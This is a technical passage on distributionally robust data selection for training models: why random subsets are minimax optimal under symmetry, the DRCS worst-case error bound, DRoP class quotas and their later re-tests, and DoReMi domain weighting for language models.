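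Equilbey also asked when the bound is informative, since the loss can't exceed $L$ and a bound above $L$ therefore adds nothing. If labels are certain, an informative bound requires a radius smaller than the shortest distance between two differently labelled examples, divided by the number of classes. An improved version removes the division. But with any radius small enough for that version, giving each example the label of its nearest kept example would classify the whole dataset correctly. On two image datasets, the bounds that didn't use the full dataset's labels were never informative.

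The numerical bound is useless, and in Equilbey's experiments a smaller radius didn't consistently mean a smaller gap between a subset's loss and the full dataset's. Minimising the mean distance gave better accuracy than random selection on the image datasets. These tests concern average performance, so they don't show whether a small radius helps under a severe reweighting. Minimising the radius also tends to keep isolated examples, which may be rare cases or corrupted ones.

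### When a random subset is minimax optimal

A selection method is minimax optimal if no other method has a lower worst-case loss. In their slides *Geometric Median (GM) Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data*, Acharya, Sanghavi and colleagues (2025) state without proof that random sampling is minimax optimal under symmetry, when nothing distinguishes one example from another.

Joshi (1979), in *The Best Strategy for Estimating the Mean of a Finite Population*, proves a related result in survey sampling about unbiased ways of estimating a population's mean from at most $m$ of its members. For any convex loss, averaging $m$ members drawn at random without replacement minimises the largest expected loss over all rearrangements of the population's values among its members. Kallus (2020), in *On the Optimality of Randomization in Experimental Design*, similarly shows that complete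 randomisation is the minimax design for experiments with two treatments if swapping participants does not change the set of possible average outcomes.

A simple case shows why symmetry favours random selection, though neither theorem is about training a model. Suppose exactly one of ten examples will be essential, nobody can tell which, and we can keep five. Under any method, the ten probabilities of being kept add up to five, so at least one of them is one half or less. A random subset keeps every example with probability exactly one half, so no method has a better worst case.

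The same reasoning works for any loss that depends on the kept examples only through their roles. Let $s$ be a scenario that gives each of $n$ examples its role in training and deployment, $\sigma s$ the same scenario with the roles shuffled, and $R(S,s)$ the resulting loss. For any selection method $\pi$ that keeps $m$ examples without knowing their roles,

$$\max_\sigma\ \mathbb{E}_{S\sim\pi}\,R(S,\sigma s)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{n!}\sum_\sigma\mathbb{E}_{S\sim\pi}\,R(S,\sigma s)=\mathbb{E}_{S\sim\text{random}}\,R(S,s).$$

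If the uncertainty set includes every shuffle of each scenario, no method beats random selection. This is because averaging over all shuffles makes every subset of size $m$ equally likely, and the maximum can't be below the average.

This result requires the distribution to be independent of the draw, and it averages the loss over possible draws. In Krause and colleagues' game, the opponent sees the chosen set first, so choosing it at random gives no protection. Weather and customers don't usually respond to which examples someone kept, so the averaged criterion is often reasonable before the draw. After the draw, though, there is only one subset, and anyone who can see that it lacks island deliveries has a reason to replace it.

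Symmetry has to cover the examples as well as the weights. Tanaka and colleagues' ball treats every weight alike, but examples differ in their inputs and labels, and a selector that uses those differences can improve on random selection. Acharya, Sanghavi and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data*, use image features to choose a subset whose average lies near the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all examples. With 20% of CIFAR-100 kept, accuracy was 55.9%, compared with 50.3% for random selection. With 60% kept, the two were almost equal, at 70.8% and 71.0%.

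Those figures are for average accuracy on clean data. The geometric median is useful against corrupted data because distant examples shift it less than they shift the mean. A rare group with unusual features would also shift it less, so the method could represent that group poorly.

People often know each example's group but have no information about which examples within a group are useful. The symmetry argument then applies inside each group. People still have to choose how many examples to keep from each group, but once they have, drawing those examples at random is minimax optimal. This is consistent with Dharmasiri and colleagues' earlier result that hard examples had no advantage over random ones once group sizes were fixed.

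## Selecting a subset by a bound on worst-case error

Distributionally Robust Coreset Selection (DRCS), which Tanaka and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, avoids retraining a model for every candidate subset. It trains one model on the full data, then calculates how far a model refitted on a subset could be from the first under any weights in the uncertainty set. If the distance is small enough, many predictions can't change, and counting them gives an upper limit on the worst-case error. The method assumes someone will refit the model once the deployment weights are known.

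### Deleting only what can't matter

Earlier work from the same group set a stricter condition for deleting an example. In *Distributionally Robust Safe Screening*, Hanada, Akahane and colleagues (2024) look for examples and features that are unnecessary under every distribution in a stated range. *Distributionally Robust Safe Sample Elimination under Covariate Shift* (2024) applies the idea to examples alone, and removes those whose deletion leaves the optimal model unchanged under any shift within the range.

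A support vector machine is a classifier with zero loss on any example it gets right by a wide enough margin. Such an example doesn't affect the trained parameters, so deleting it leaves the classifier unchanged. Ordinary safe screening finds these examples before training finishes, to save computation. The robust version selects only examples that provably keep their wide margin under every possible weighting.

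Screening doesn't let the user choose the size of the subset. If the test shows that 30% of the examples can be removed, the other 70% are kept. With logistic regression, no example can be removed, because the logistic loss never reaches zero and every example affects the parameters at least slightly. DRCS allows deletion to change the model and bounds the change. *Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift* later used computable worst-case bounds to eliminate features.

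### How far the refitted model can move

The theorem behind DRCS covers two-class models that compute a score $\theta^\top\phi(x)$ from a fixed list of features $\phi(x)$ and predict the positive class if the score is at least zero. With $v_i$ marking the kept examples and $w_i$ their weights, as in the previous section, refitting minimises

$$P_{v,w}(\theta)=\frac{\sum_i v_iw_i\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i v_iw_i}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2,$$

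where the loss is convex and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large parameters. Let $\hat\theta$ be the model trained on all the data with equal weights, and $\theta(v,w)$ the refitted one.

The penalty makes the objective curve upwards at a known minimum rate, a property called strong convexity. Moving away from the lowest point therefore raises the objective by at least a known amount:

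$$P_{v,w}(\hat\theta)-P_{v,w}(\theta(v,w))\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta(v,w)\|^2.$$

The first term on the left is easy to compute, but the second would require retraining. DRCS replaces it with a lower estimate from the dual problem, a companion maximisation problem whose value $D_{v,w}$ never exceeds the minimum of $P_{v,w}$. Training on the full data also yields a solution $\hat\alpha$ to the dual problem, which DRCS reuses for every subset. The difference between the two values is the duality gap,

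$$\mathrm{DG}(v,w)=P_{v,w}(\hat\theta)-D_{v,w}(\hat\alpha),$$

and it follows that the refitted model lies within a ball around the full-data model:

$$\|\theta(v,w)-\hat\theta\|\ \le\ R=\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{DG}(v,w)}{\lambda}}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$ and a gap of 0.002, for example, the radius is 0.2.

The weights are still unknown, so DRCS uses the ones that make the gap largest. Tanaka and colleagues treat the gap as an upward-curving quadratic function of the weights, so its maximum within the L2 ball lies on the ball's surface. They find this maximum by solving an eigenvalue problem, which identifies the directions in which changing the weights raises the gap most. The formula in their preprint omits the division by the total weight of the kept examples. The gap is quadratic only if that total stays fixed.

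### Counting predictions that can't change

If the parameters move by at most $R$, the score of an input $x$ moves by at most $\|\phi(x)\|R$. The refitted model is therefore certain to classify a validation example $(x,y)$ correctly, with $y$ equal to 1 or −1, if

$$y\,\hat\theta^\top\phi(x)>\|\phi(x)\|\,R.$$

If $R$ is 0.2 and $\|\phi(x)\|$ is 2, the score can move by at most 0.4. A positive example with a score of 0.5 is certified, but one with a score of 0.3 is not. The bound counts every uncertified example as an error, including those the refitted model would classify correctly.

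The last step is to find the least favourable weights for the validation examples, within a second L2 ball of radius $Q$. If $k$ of the $n'$ validation examples are certified, Tanaka and colleagues' bound on the worst-case error simplifies to

$$1-\frac{k}{n'}+\frac{Q}{n'}\sqrt{\frac{k(n'-k)}{n'}}.$$

With 100 validation examples, this gives the following guarantees.

| Certified examples | $Q=0$ | $Q=1$ | $Q=3.54$ |
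|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 12.7% |
| 90 | 10.0% | 13.0% | 20.6% |
| 60 | 40.0% | 44.9% | 57.3% |

The formula assumes that the total validation weight stays at $n'$. The preprint's definition of the ball doesn't require this, and if the total could vary, the 20.6% would become 21.3%.

The bound depends on the subset only through $k$. Once more than half the validation examples are certified, each additional certified example lowers the bound for any $Q$. A larger $Q$ therefore weakens the guarantee for every subset but doesn't change which subset has the best guarantee.

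The validation examples have almost no influence on the choice either. Reducing $R$ never reduces the number of certified examples, so the subset with the smallest worst-case gap also has the lowest bound, apart from ties. The greedy algorithms therefore select by the gap alone. Adding 500 validation examples from a rare group would change the guarantee but not the subset selected.

The two sets of weights can also be inconsistent with each other. For a crop model, the bound allows training weights from a mild year together with validation weights from a hot one, although a model refitted for a hot year would use hot-year weights for both. Allowing such mismatched pairs leaves the bound valid but makes it looser than necessary.

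### Greedy deletion and its cost

Tanaka and colleagues describe three greedy algorithms. The naive one starts from the full dataset. At each step, it tries deleting each remaining example and makes the deletion that leaves the smallest worst-case gap, until $m$ examples remain. Each trial requires solving an eigenvalue problem, which takes on the order of $n^3$ operations for $n$ examples. Reducing 1,000 examples to 500 takes about 375,000 trials, or roughly $4\times10^{14}$ operations.

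One way to reduce computation is to find the worst weights once and hold them fixed. Each trial then needs only a small update to a few sums. But the worst weights change as examples are removed, so the gap under the old weights no longer gives a guarantee. A valid guarantee requires solving the eigenvalue problem again for the final subset.

It takes even less computation to score each example once, by the effect of deleting it, and then delete all the least important ones together. But these scores don't account for how the deletions interact, so this method could remove a whole group of similar examples.

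Solving even one eigenvalue problem takes a lot of computation for a large dataset. With 40,000 examples, it takes 64,000 times as many operations as with 1,000, and the matrix has 1.6 billion entries.

### What a small gap rewards

Minimising the gap turns out to be a form of gradient matching. At the full-data solution, the dual variables are determined by the slope of the loss on each example. Substituting them into the gap gives

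$$R=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\Big\|\frac{\sum_i v_iw_i\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)}{\sum_i v_iw_i}-\frac1n\sum_i\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta)\Big\|.$$

The first term inside the norm is the average loss gradient of the kept examples under the deployment weights, and the second is the unweighted average over the full data. DRCS therefore searches for a subset whose weighted gradient stays close to the full-data average under every weighting. CRAIG also matches the full-data gradient, but it chooses the weights itself, whereas DRCS prepares for the worst case among weights that the deployment will set.

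The target is the original training average even when the deployment data has shifted. If the new weights should change the model a lot, that change is counted as a risk in the bound. A subset can therefore get a low bound because it lacks the examples that would make the model adapt.

The earlier courier example, in which island deliveries took 11 days and the full-data prediction was two days, shows this, although it predicts a number rather than a class. With no penalty and squared loss, the ball's radius is simply the distance between two days and the weighted average of the kept deliveries. If the total kept weight is fixed, its largest value over training weights within a distance $S$ of uniform is

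$$|\bar y_S-2|+\frac{S\,s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\bar y_S$ is the unweighted average of the $m$ kept deliveries and $s$ is their standard deviation. The table compares two subsets of 20 deliveries for $S=1$.

| Kept deliveries | Average | Standard deviation | Largest movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of two days | 2 days | 0 | 0 |
| 9 of one day, 10 of two days, 1 of 11 days | 2 days | 2.12 days | 0.47 days |

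This measure favours the subset with no island deliveries, because no weighting can change its prediction. The other subset has the same proportions as the full data and could adapt if island deliveries became more common, but under this measure that ability is a disadvantage. Classification models with more features can adapt in more ways, but for them too the radius grows when the kept gradients vary more.

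The guaranteed accuracy also can't exceed the full-data model's accuracy. An example that the full-data model gets wrong is never certified, because the left-hand side of the certification condition is zero or negative for that example. If the full-data model is the one from the first section, which is right on 98% of the majority and 20% of the minority, DRCS counts four fifths of the minority as errors for every subset. This includes a balanced subset, even though training on it might produce a model that gets most of the minority right.

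This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the true worst-case error can be much lower than the bound, and a subset chosen by the bound can still perform well. But the method makes most sense when the full-data model is already good enough across the whole range of deployments and refitting it on a small, unevenly weighted subset might make it worse.

### How the penalty affects the guarantee

Tanaka and colleagues also examined how $\lambda$ affects how much data can be deleted before the guarantee fails. The effect isn't obvious from the formula for $R$, because a stronger penalty shrinks the ball but also shrinks the scores, so a smaller movement is enough to change each prediction.

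In a one-parameter model the net effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a single feature, always 1 or −1, indicates the right label in 80% of the training examples and the wrong one in the other 20%. Deletion and reweighting together change the 80% to some other share $p$. With the logistic loss, the gap certifies the correct predictions as long as

$$|p-0.8|<\lambda\hat\theta.$$

| $\lambda$ | Full-data parameter $\hat\theta$ | Change in $p$ that the guarantee survives |
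|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.31 | 1.3 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 9.0 points |
| 1 | 0.24 | 24.0 points |

The refitted model would make the same predictions until $p$ fell to 50%, a drop of 30 points, at every value of $\lambda$. The guarantee covers nearly all of that drop when the penalty is strong, but with a weak penalty it stops holding long before the predictions change.

In this model, the penalty doesn't affect which class is predicted, so a large $\lambda$ doesn't reduce accuracy. In a model with many features, a strong penalty can prevent the model from learning weaker patterns and raise its error on ordinary data. Raising $\lambda$ to certify more predictions could then make the model less accurate. It would be sensible to choose $\lambda$ by validation error first, then check how much deletion the guarantee allows.

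### How large a shift a radius of one allows

The preprint assumes that the radius $S$ of the training-weight ball is at most 1. Tanaka and colleagues describe this as a focus on cases where the training and test distributions don't differ substantially. The limit also keeps the weights from becoming negative, since none can move by more than 1.

But a fixed radius allows less shift as the dataset grows, because the distance adds up over all the examples whose weights change. The next table shows what $S=1$ allows for the smallest and largest tabular datasets in their experiments and for their image dataset. It assumes half the examples are positive, and the last column also assumes the total weight is fixed.

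| Training examples | Largest weight for the whole positive class | Largest share of a group with 5% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 270 | 1.086 | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.045 | 5.7% |
| 40,000 | 1.007 | 5.1% |

In the experiments, changing the weight of the positive class gives a radius of $\sqrt{n^+}\,|a-1|$, by the earlier formula. With 20,000 positives, raising their weight by 1% gives a radius of 1.41, and raising it by 50% gives 70.7. Even with 135 positives, a 50% increase gives 5.8. Any class shift large enough to matter in practice therefore violates the preprint's assumption.

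The guarantee can still hold with a larger radius. The ball then includes negative weights, which no real deployment has and which can destroy the convexity that the proof needs. But the proof still works for every weighting in the ball that has no negative weights, provided that the total kept weight is positive. Including impossible weightings in the search for the largest gap can only make the bound looser. With a radius of 70.7, the bound may be so loose that it certifies few or no predictions.

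### Whether reweighting a class tests covariate shift

As the first section noted, a change in class proportions usually isn't a covariate shift. Suppose that 60% of the patients with a certain set of symptoms have a disease. Raising the weight of every sick patient to 1.5 changes this to

$$\frac{0.6\times1.5}{0.6\times1.5+0.4}\approx69\%.$$

Under covariate shift it would stay at 60%. The two kinds of shift coincide only if the inputs determine the label completely.

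The theorem also covers covariate shifts of the same size as this class change, because the ball that the class change defines contains them too. But an experiment that changed only the class weights would not show how well a subset works when certain inputs become more common. A direct test would give more weight to hot days, older patients or images from one camera, whatever their labels, and compare the refitted models.

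The same radius also allows different amounts of reweighting for different shifts. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, doubling the weight of a group of 50 moves the weight vector by about 7.1, as does raising the weight of 500 positives by 32%. Someone who sets the radius from a plausible class change may therefore get much more or much less protection against other shifts than they expect.

### What the experiments can support

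Tanaka and colleagues tested DRCS on five small tabular datasets, with 270 to 1,000 examples each, and on a two-class task made from CIFAR-10, with 40,000 images and a ResNet-50 network. They conclude that the method is effective. However, they compare it with the baselines only in graphs and don't give the margins in the text, so it's hard to tell how large any advantage is or whether it would justify the extra computation.

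The small datasets limit the precision of any comparison. If a fifth of a 270-example dataset were used for validation, each example would change the unweighted error by nearly two percentage points, and a group with 5% of the data would have two or three validation examples. The bound holds exactly for the weighted error on those examples, but it is only an estimate for new data. Reweighting makes the estimate less reliable because it can give a few examples most of the weight.

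The image task is large enough to be more informative, but the preprint describes it less precisely. The main text names the second greedy algorithm for the image experiment, while an appendix names the third. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, so a two-class task with 40,000 images has to merge several of the original classes. If only the weight of the merged positive class changes, the proportions of the original classes within it stay the same, so the test would not cover a deployment in which, say, one kind of animal becomes ten times as common.

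### From convex models to deep networks

The theorem applies to models such as logistic regression and kernel methods, in which the features are fixed and the training objective is convex. A deep network learns its features during training and its objective isn't convex, so a refitted network could end up far from the original even when the reweighted data have a very similar gradient.

Tanaka and colleagues suggest two ways to apply DRCS to deep networks. One is to fine-tune only part of the network. If all layers except the last stay frozen, their outputs are fixed features, and the theorem covers training the last layer with a convex loss and an L2 penalty. The guarantee then applies to refitting the last layer of a two-class model on the kept examples, but not to retraining the whole network on them. If the frozen layers were trained on the full dataset, the subset reduces storage and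 the compute for later fine-tuning, but not the compute for the original training.

The other way is to use the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network by a straight-line extrapolation from its starting parameters $\theta_0$:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The approximate model uses the gradient at the starting point as its fixed features, so training it is a convex problem. The approximation is good for very wide networks whose parameters barely move during training. In ordinary networks, the parameters often move further and the network learns new features as they do. In that case, DRCS can still bound the approximate model's predictions, but the real network may differ from that model by more than the margin that certified a prediction. Extending the guarantee to the real network would also require a bound on that difference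 for every weighting in the ball.

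## Setting quotas by class, group and domain

The bound in the previous section lets the weight of every example change separately. People often know which classes, groups or sources of text might become more common. They can then decide how many examples to keep from each and draw those examples at random. Vysogorets and colleagues developed Distributionally Robust Pruning (DRoP), which sets quotas for classes in this way. Developers of language models set similar quotas for web pages, books and code.

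### The best class sizes in a two-class model

DRoP's quotas come from the earlier two-class model, in which a threshold separates an easy class (average −1, standard deviation 0.5) from a hard one (average 1, standard deviation 1). A threshold $t$ misclassifies the easy examples above it and the hard examples below it, so the two error rates are

$$R_0(t)=\Phi\Big(\frac{-1-t}{0.5}\Big),\qquad R_1(t)=\Phi\Big(\frac{t-1}{1}\Big),$$

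where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With equally common classes, the average error was lowest at $t=-0.17$, where the error rates are 4.8% and 12.1%.

Lowering the threshold removes errors from the hard class and adds errors to the easy one. The larger error rate is therefore smallest where the two are equal, which happens when the threshold lies the same number of standard deviations from both averages:

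$$\frac{t+1}{0.5}=\frac{1-t}{1},\qquad\text{so } t=-\tfrac13 .$$

This is 1.33 standard deviations from each average, and both error rates are 9.1%. Accuracy on the hard class rises by three points, while the average error rises only from 8.5% to 9.1%.

Ordinary training minimises the average error, but it reaches the same threshold if the training set has the right class sizes. Let $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ be the shares of the two classes and $f_0$ and $f_1$ their densities. The average error is lowest where a small move of the threshold adds as many errors in one class as it removes from the other:

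$$\phi_0f_0(t)=\phi_1f_1(t).$$

At a given number of standard deviations from the average, a normal density is inversely proportional to its standard deviation. The easy class therefore has twice the density of the hard class at $t=-1/3$, and the two sides balance only if

$$\frac{\phi_0}{\phi_1}=\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}=\frac12 .$$

So the subset should contain two hard examples for every easy one. Halving a dataset with 200 examples of each class would mean keeping about 67 easy examples and 133 hard ones. Vysogorets and colleagues pruned ten random datasets of this size in these proportions, and the resulting thresholds averaged close to −1/3.

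The result also requires the classes to be far enough apart. If they overlap too much, assigning every example to the hard class gives a lower average error than any threshold between the two class means.

### Why deletion within a class has to be random

In the derivation, the class shares change and the densities stay fixed. Random deletion within each class has the same effect, apart from sampling noise. A method that picks which examples to delete usually changes the densities too, and the two changes can cancel out.

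This happened in the earlier example, where we deleted every point within 0.4 of its class average. The hard class's share of the data rose to 62%, but the best threshold stayed the same, because each class's density near the threshold rose by the same factor as its size fell.

### From deviations to error rates

For photographs, Vysogorets and colleagues set each class's quota using its error rate, because an image has no single number whose standard deviation could be used. They considered measuring how widely a class's features spread around their average, but such estimates are noisy for small classes and hard to connect to accuracy.

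A preliminary model trained on the full data gives each class $k$ a recall $r_k$, the fraction of that class's validation examples that the model gets right. If $d$ is the kept fraction for the whole dataset, $N$ its size and $N_k$ the size of class $k$, DRoP keeps the fraction

$$d_k=d\,\frac{1-r_k}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_k\frac{N_k}{N}(1-r_k).$$

$Z$ is the average error rate, so a class with twice the average error keeps twice the average fraction of its examples. Those examples are drawn at random.

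The next table applies the formula to three classes of equal size.

| Recall | Error rate | Fraction kept (half the data) | Fraction kept (60% of the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1875 | 0.267 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.533 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9375 | 1 |

When DRoP keeps 60% of the data, the formula calls for 112.5% of the weakest class, which is impossible. DRoP instead keeps the whole class and divides the excess between the other two in proportion to their errors. If this fills another class, DRoP repeats the step.

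Error rates are an imperfect substitute for standard deviations when setting quotas. In the two-class model, errors of 4.8% in the easy class and 12.1% in the hard one would lead DRoP to keep 2.5 hard examples for every easy one instead of two. The best threshold then moves to −0.39, with errors of 11.1% in the easy class and 8.2% in the hard one. These quotas overcorrect by making the easy class the weaker one, although its 11.1% error is still lower than the hard class's original 12.1%.

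The formula has a more serious problem with very easy classes. A class with perfect recall on the validation set gets a quota of zero, and a model trained without any examples of a class will misclassify every image in it. The quotas of easy classes are also noisy. With 50 validation images and a true recall of 90%, the standard error is about four points, so the measured error could easily be 6% or 14%. At 14%, the class would get more than twice as many examples as at 6%.

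DRoP doesn't need much computation. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, training the preliminary model for more than ten passes didn't improve DRoP's results, while the final models trained for 160 and 200 passes. But DRoP needs labelled validation data for every class.

### Results on equally common classes

The table below compares DRoP with the full data and with the random baseline. Each cell gives worst-class accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

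| Dataset | Full data | Random half | DRoP, half kept | DRoP, 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.8% (92.8%) | 80.1% (89.6%) | 85.9% (89.5%) | 82.1% (86.5%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.8% (70.0%) | 30.1% (64.8%) | 45.3% (63.7%) | 34.3% (57.2%) |
| TinyImageNet | 17.8% (61.6%) | 10.0% (53.6%) | 20.0% (51.3%) | 16.2% (45.8%) |

The most striking result comes from a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-100, where using quotas to delete half the data raised the weakest class's accuracy by almost ten points. Vysogorets and colleagues write that worst-class accuracy rose to 45.4% for a loss of under 6% of average performance, but their detailed figures show 45.3% and a loss of 6.3 points. Most of that loss comes from halving the data, since keeping a random half loses 5.2 points. Compared with the random half, the quotas lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points and raised the weakest class's accuracy by 15.2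 points.

DRoP loses its advantage over the full data when the subset is cut to 30%, where its worst-class accuracy is lower on all three datasets. It is still much better than a random 30%, which gave worst-class accuracies of 75.5%, 24.7% and 8.7%.

Random deletion within classes mattered as much as the two-class model suggests. When Vysogorets and colleagues used DRoP's quotas on half of CIFAR-100 but selected the examples in each class by difficulty score, worst-class accuracy was 30.1% with GraNd and 34.0% with the forgetting score. Without the quotas, the same scores gave 31.7% and 34.0%, so the quotas did not help. In the reverse test, they kept the class sizes that each score produced but selected the examples at random, which often did better than selecting them by score.

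A larger network can help the weakest class about as much as DRoP does. On the full CIFAR-100 data, a network with 125 million parameters scored almost ten points higher in worst-class accuracy and four points higher in average accuracy than the VGG-19 with 20 million. DRoP improved the larger network too. Still, someone who can use a larger model may not need to give up average accuracy to protect the weakest class.

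### Deleting examples or weighting them

Another way to favour difficult classes is to keep all the data and give those classes more weight in the loss. Sinha and colleagues' class-wise difficulty-based weighting (CDB-W) measures each class's accuracy during training and updates the weights as accuracy changes. *Delving into Semantic Scale Imbalance* (2022) describes the weight as a nonlinear function of one minus the class's accuracy. Vysogorets and colleagues used the simplest version, in which the weight equals one minus recall. DRoP uses the same proportions, so comparing it with CDB-W mainly compares deletion with weighting.

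On the full CIFAR-100 data, CDB-W raised worst-class accuracy by 5.7 points over ordinary training, while DRoP raised it by 9.5 points with half the data. One possible reason is that weights lose much of their effect once a network fits almost every training example, as in the CelebA experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, whereas deletion changes which examples the network can fit. This result doesn't show that deletion is generally better than weighting, because it covers only one weighting method in its simplest form. *Delving into Semantic Scale Imbalance* reports that its own class weighting outperformed the CDB loss on an imbalanced version of ImageNet.

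Weighting didn't repair a badly chosen subset either. Vysogorets and colleagues trained with CDB-W on data pruned by EL2N, and the result was clearly worse than DRoP on the class measures. Computing the EL2N scores with a preliminary model trained by CDB-W gave some of the largest gaps between classes in their study.

Quotas and weights can also be used together. *Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning* (2026) splits the error from pruning into one part that depends on how well the kept examples represent each class and another that depends on how far the class shares in training are from those in the target data. Weighting the classes after pruning can remove the second part but not the first. A practitioner could therefore keep extra examples of difficult classes when pruning and set the weights once the deployment shares are known.

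### Unequal classes and spurious correlations

DRoP's formula sets the fraction kept from each class, whereas the two-class derivation sets the final class sizes. If a rare class and a common one have the same error rate, DRoP keeps the same fraction of each, so the rare class stays rare. But a model usually makes more errors on classes with few examples, so DRoP's quotas partly correct the imbalance.

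Vysogorets and colleagues tested this by removing images from TinyImageNet classes until the largest class had 2, 5 or 20 times as many images as the smallest. DRoP beat EL2N on both average and class measures at every level of imbalance. It also almost always reduced the differences between classes compared with using the full imbalanced dataset, with or without CDB-W. These results are in graphs, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

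On Waterbirds, DRoP applied the quotas to the four combinations of bird and background instead of to the two kinds of bird. Worst-group accuracy improved significantly and was comparable to that of several more elaborate methods trained on the full data. DRoP took the figures for those methods from another paper. The comparison favours DRoP in that it used group labels for the training images, while at least one competitor, Just Train Twice, was designed to work without them.

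The average accuracy of these subsets depends heavily on the mix of groups assumed at deployment. If each group is weighted by its share of the training data, average accuracy falls sharply when DRoP keeps 40% or less of the data, because the common groups have lost most of their examples. DRoP remains strong relative to the other pruning methods if every test image counts equally. The test set has 2,255 landbird images and 642 waterbird images on each background, so the rare combinations count for much more there than in training.

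### A later test by another group

*RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) tested DRoP, under its earlier name MetriQ, on six datasets. The next table gives worst-group accuracy for four of them, averaged over three runs, with each class as a group.

| Dataset | Full data | DRoP, half kept | DRoP, 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 55.0% | 54.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet | 20.7% | 0% | 0% |
| CelebA | 90.1% | 91.7% | 89.4% |
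| iNaturalist | 69.7% | 66.0% | 65.1% |

Hassan and colleagues did not reproduce DRoP's gain over the full data on CIFAR-100. Their ResNet-18 already reached 55.0% on its weakest class with the full data, so there may have been less to gain. DRoP reached 54.0% on the weakest class, compared with 43.7% for each of two other methods that choose one fixed subset. But drawing a fresh random half of the data for every pass also gave 54.0%, and its average accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 69.5% for DRoP. This is a simple alternative for anyone who can store the full dataset.

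At every size tested on ImageNet, DRoP left at least one class with no correct predictions. The zero quota for classes with perfect recall could explain this, because a strong model is likely to classify every validation image correctly in some of the 1,000 classes. But three other pruning methods also had a worst-class accuracy of zero, so something else in the set-up may be responsible.

The best evidence for quotas in this test comes from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in 13 broad classes. The largest class has 196,613 images and the smallest has 381. When 10% of the images were kept, DRoP's worst-class accuracy was 65.1%, while random subsets redrawn for each pass reached at most 3.4%. Each random subset has only about 38 images of the smallest class.

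RCAP, Hassan and colleagues' own method, recalculates the quotas after every pass. If $p_j$ is the share of class $j$ in the full data and $E_j$ the total loss on its selected examples, the number of examples for the next pass is proportional to

$$\sqrt{p_jE_j}.$$

Suppose the total losses of the three equal classes from the earlier example are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 5, the same as their error rates. When half the data is kept, the square-root formula keeps fractions of 0.32, 0.46 and 0.72 of the classes, a milder adjustment than DRoP's 0.19, 0.38 and 0.94. The formula favours weak classes, but it isn't a worst-case criterion, because the square root comes from minimising an approximation to the average loss.

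RCAP had the highest worst-group accuracy on every dataset and at every size tested. With 10% of the data in each pass, it reached 48.3% on CIFAR-100 and 26.0% on ImageNet. It chooses a new subset after each pass, so the full dataset has to be kept. It saves training time but doesn't produce a small subset that could be stored or reused.

### What has to be known in advance

Quotas require a class or group label for every training example and enough validation examples to estimate each group's error. People also have to choose the groups whose shares will change at deployment.

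Suppose a hospital sets quotas by diagnosis, but the deployment differs in the type of scanner. Random deletion within a diagnosis keeps the scanners in roughly their original proportions, so the quotas give no deliberate protection against this shift. They can also do harm by keeping fewer images from a scanner than random selection would. If an easy diagnosis has 1,000 images, 20 of them from an old scanner, the quota of 0.1875 in the earlier example keeps about four of the 20, while a random half of the dataset would keep about ten. If those 20 images belonged to the hardest diagnosis, DRoP would keep about 19, so whether the old scanner is protected depends on the diagnosis.

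Even with the right groups, DRoP doesn't guarantee the best worst-case performance. It measures errors once, using a model trained on the full data, and never checks which group is weakest after pruning. In the two-class model, one round of correction made the easy class the weaker one.

### Domain weights for language models

People who train language models face the same choice on a larger scale. They draw text from several domains, such as web pages, encyclopaedias, books and code, and must decide how much of each to use before they know what users will ask. *Olmix* (2026) defines a mixture as a list of shares $p_i$. If training uses $R$ tokens (words or pieces of words), $p_iR$ of them come from domain $i$.

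Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, treat this as a worst-case problem in which the deployment could be any mixture of the domains. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on a default mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, to minimise its worst excess loss over the domains, and record the domain weights used at each step.
3. Average those weights and train the large model on a mixture with these shares.

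The excess loss is the difference between the proxy's loss and the reference model's loss. If $L_i(\theta)$ is the average loss per token in domain $i$, the second step solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\alpha\ \sum_i\alpha_i\big[L_i(\theta)-L_i(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ are nonnegative and add up to 1.

Without the reference model, the worst domain would often be the one whose text is hardest to predict, whatever the model has learnt. Suppose the proxy's loss is 3.0 on chat logs and 1.5 on code, and the reference model's losses are 2.9 and 1.1. The chat logs have the higher loss, but their excess over the reference model's loss is only 0.1, compared with 0.4 for code. Code gets more weight because the reference model's lower loss is evidence that a small model can learn more about it.

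DoReMi changes the weights gradually. At each step it multiplies each weight by the exponential of that domain's excess loss, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If code and chat logs started with equal weights and had the losses above, one step would change the weights to 57% for code and 43% for chat logs. DoReMi also mixes in a tiny equal share for every domain, so no weight can reach zero.

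Xie and colleagues tested this on The Pile, an 800 GB collection of text from 22 domains. The two small models had 280 million parameters each, the large one had 8 billion, and finding the weights took 8% of the compute used to train the large model. The highest loss per token in any domain fell from 1.71 to 1.46, and the average over domains fell from 1.64 to 1.40. Average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points.

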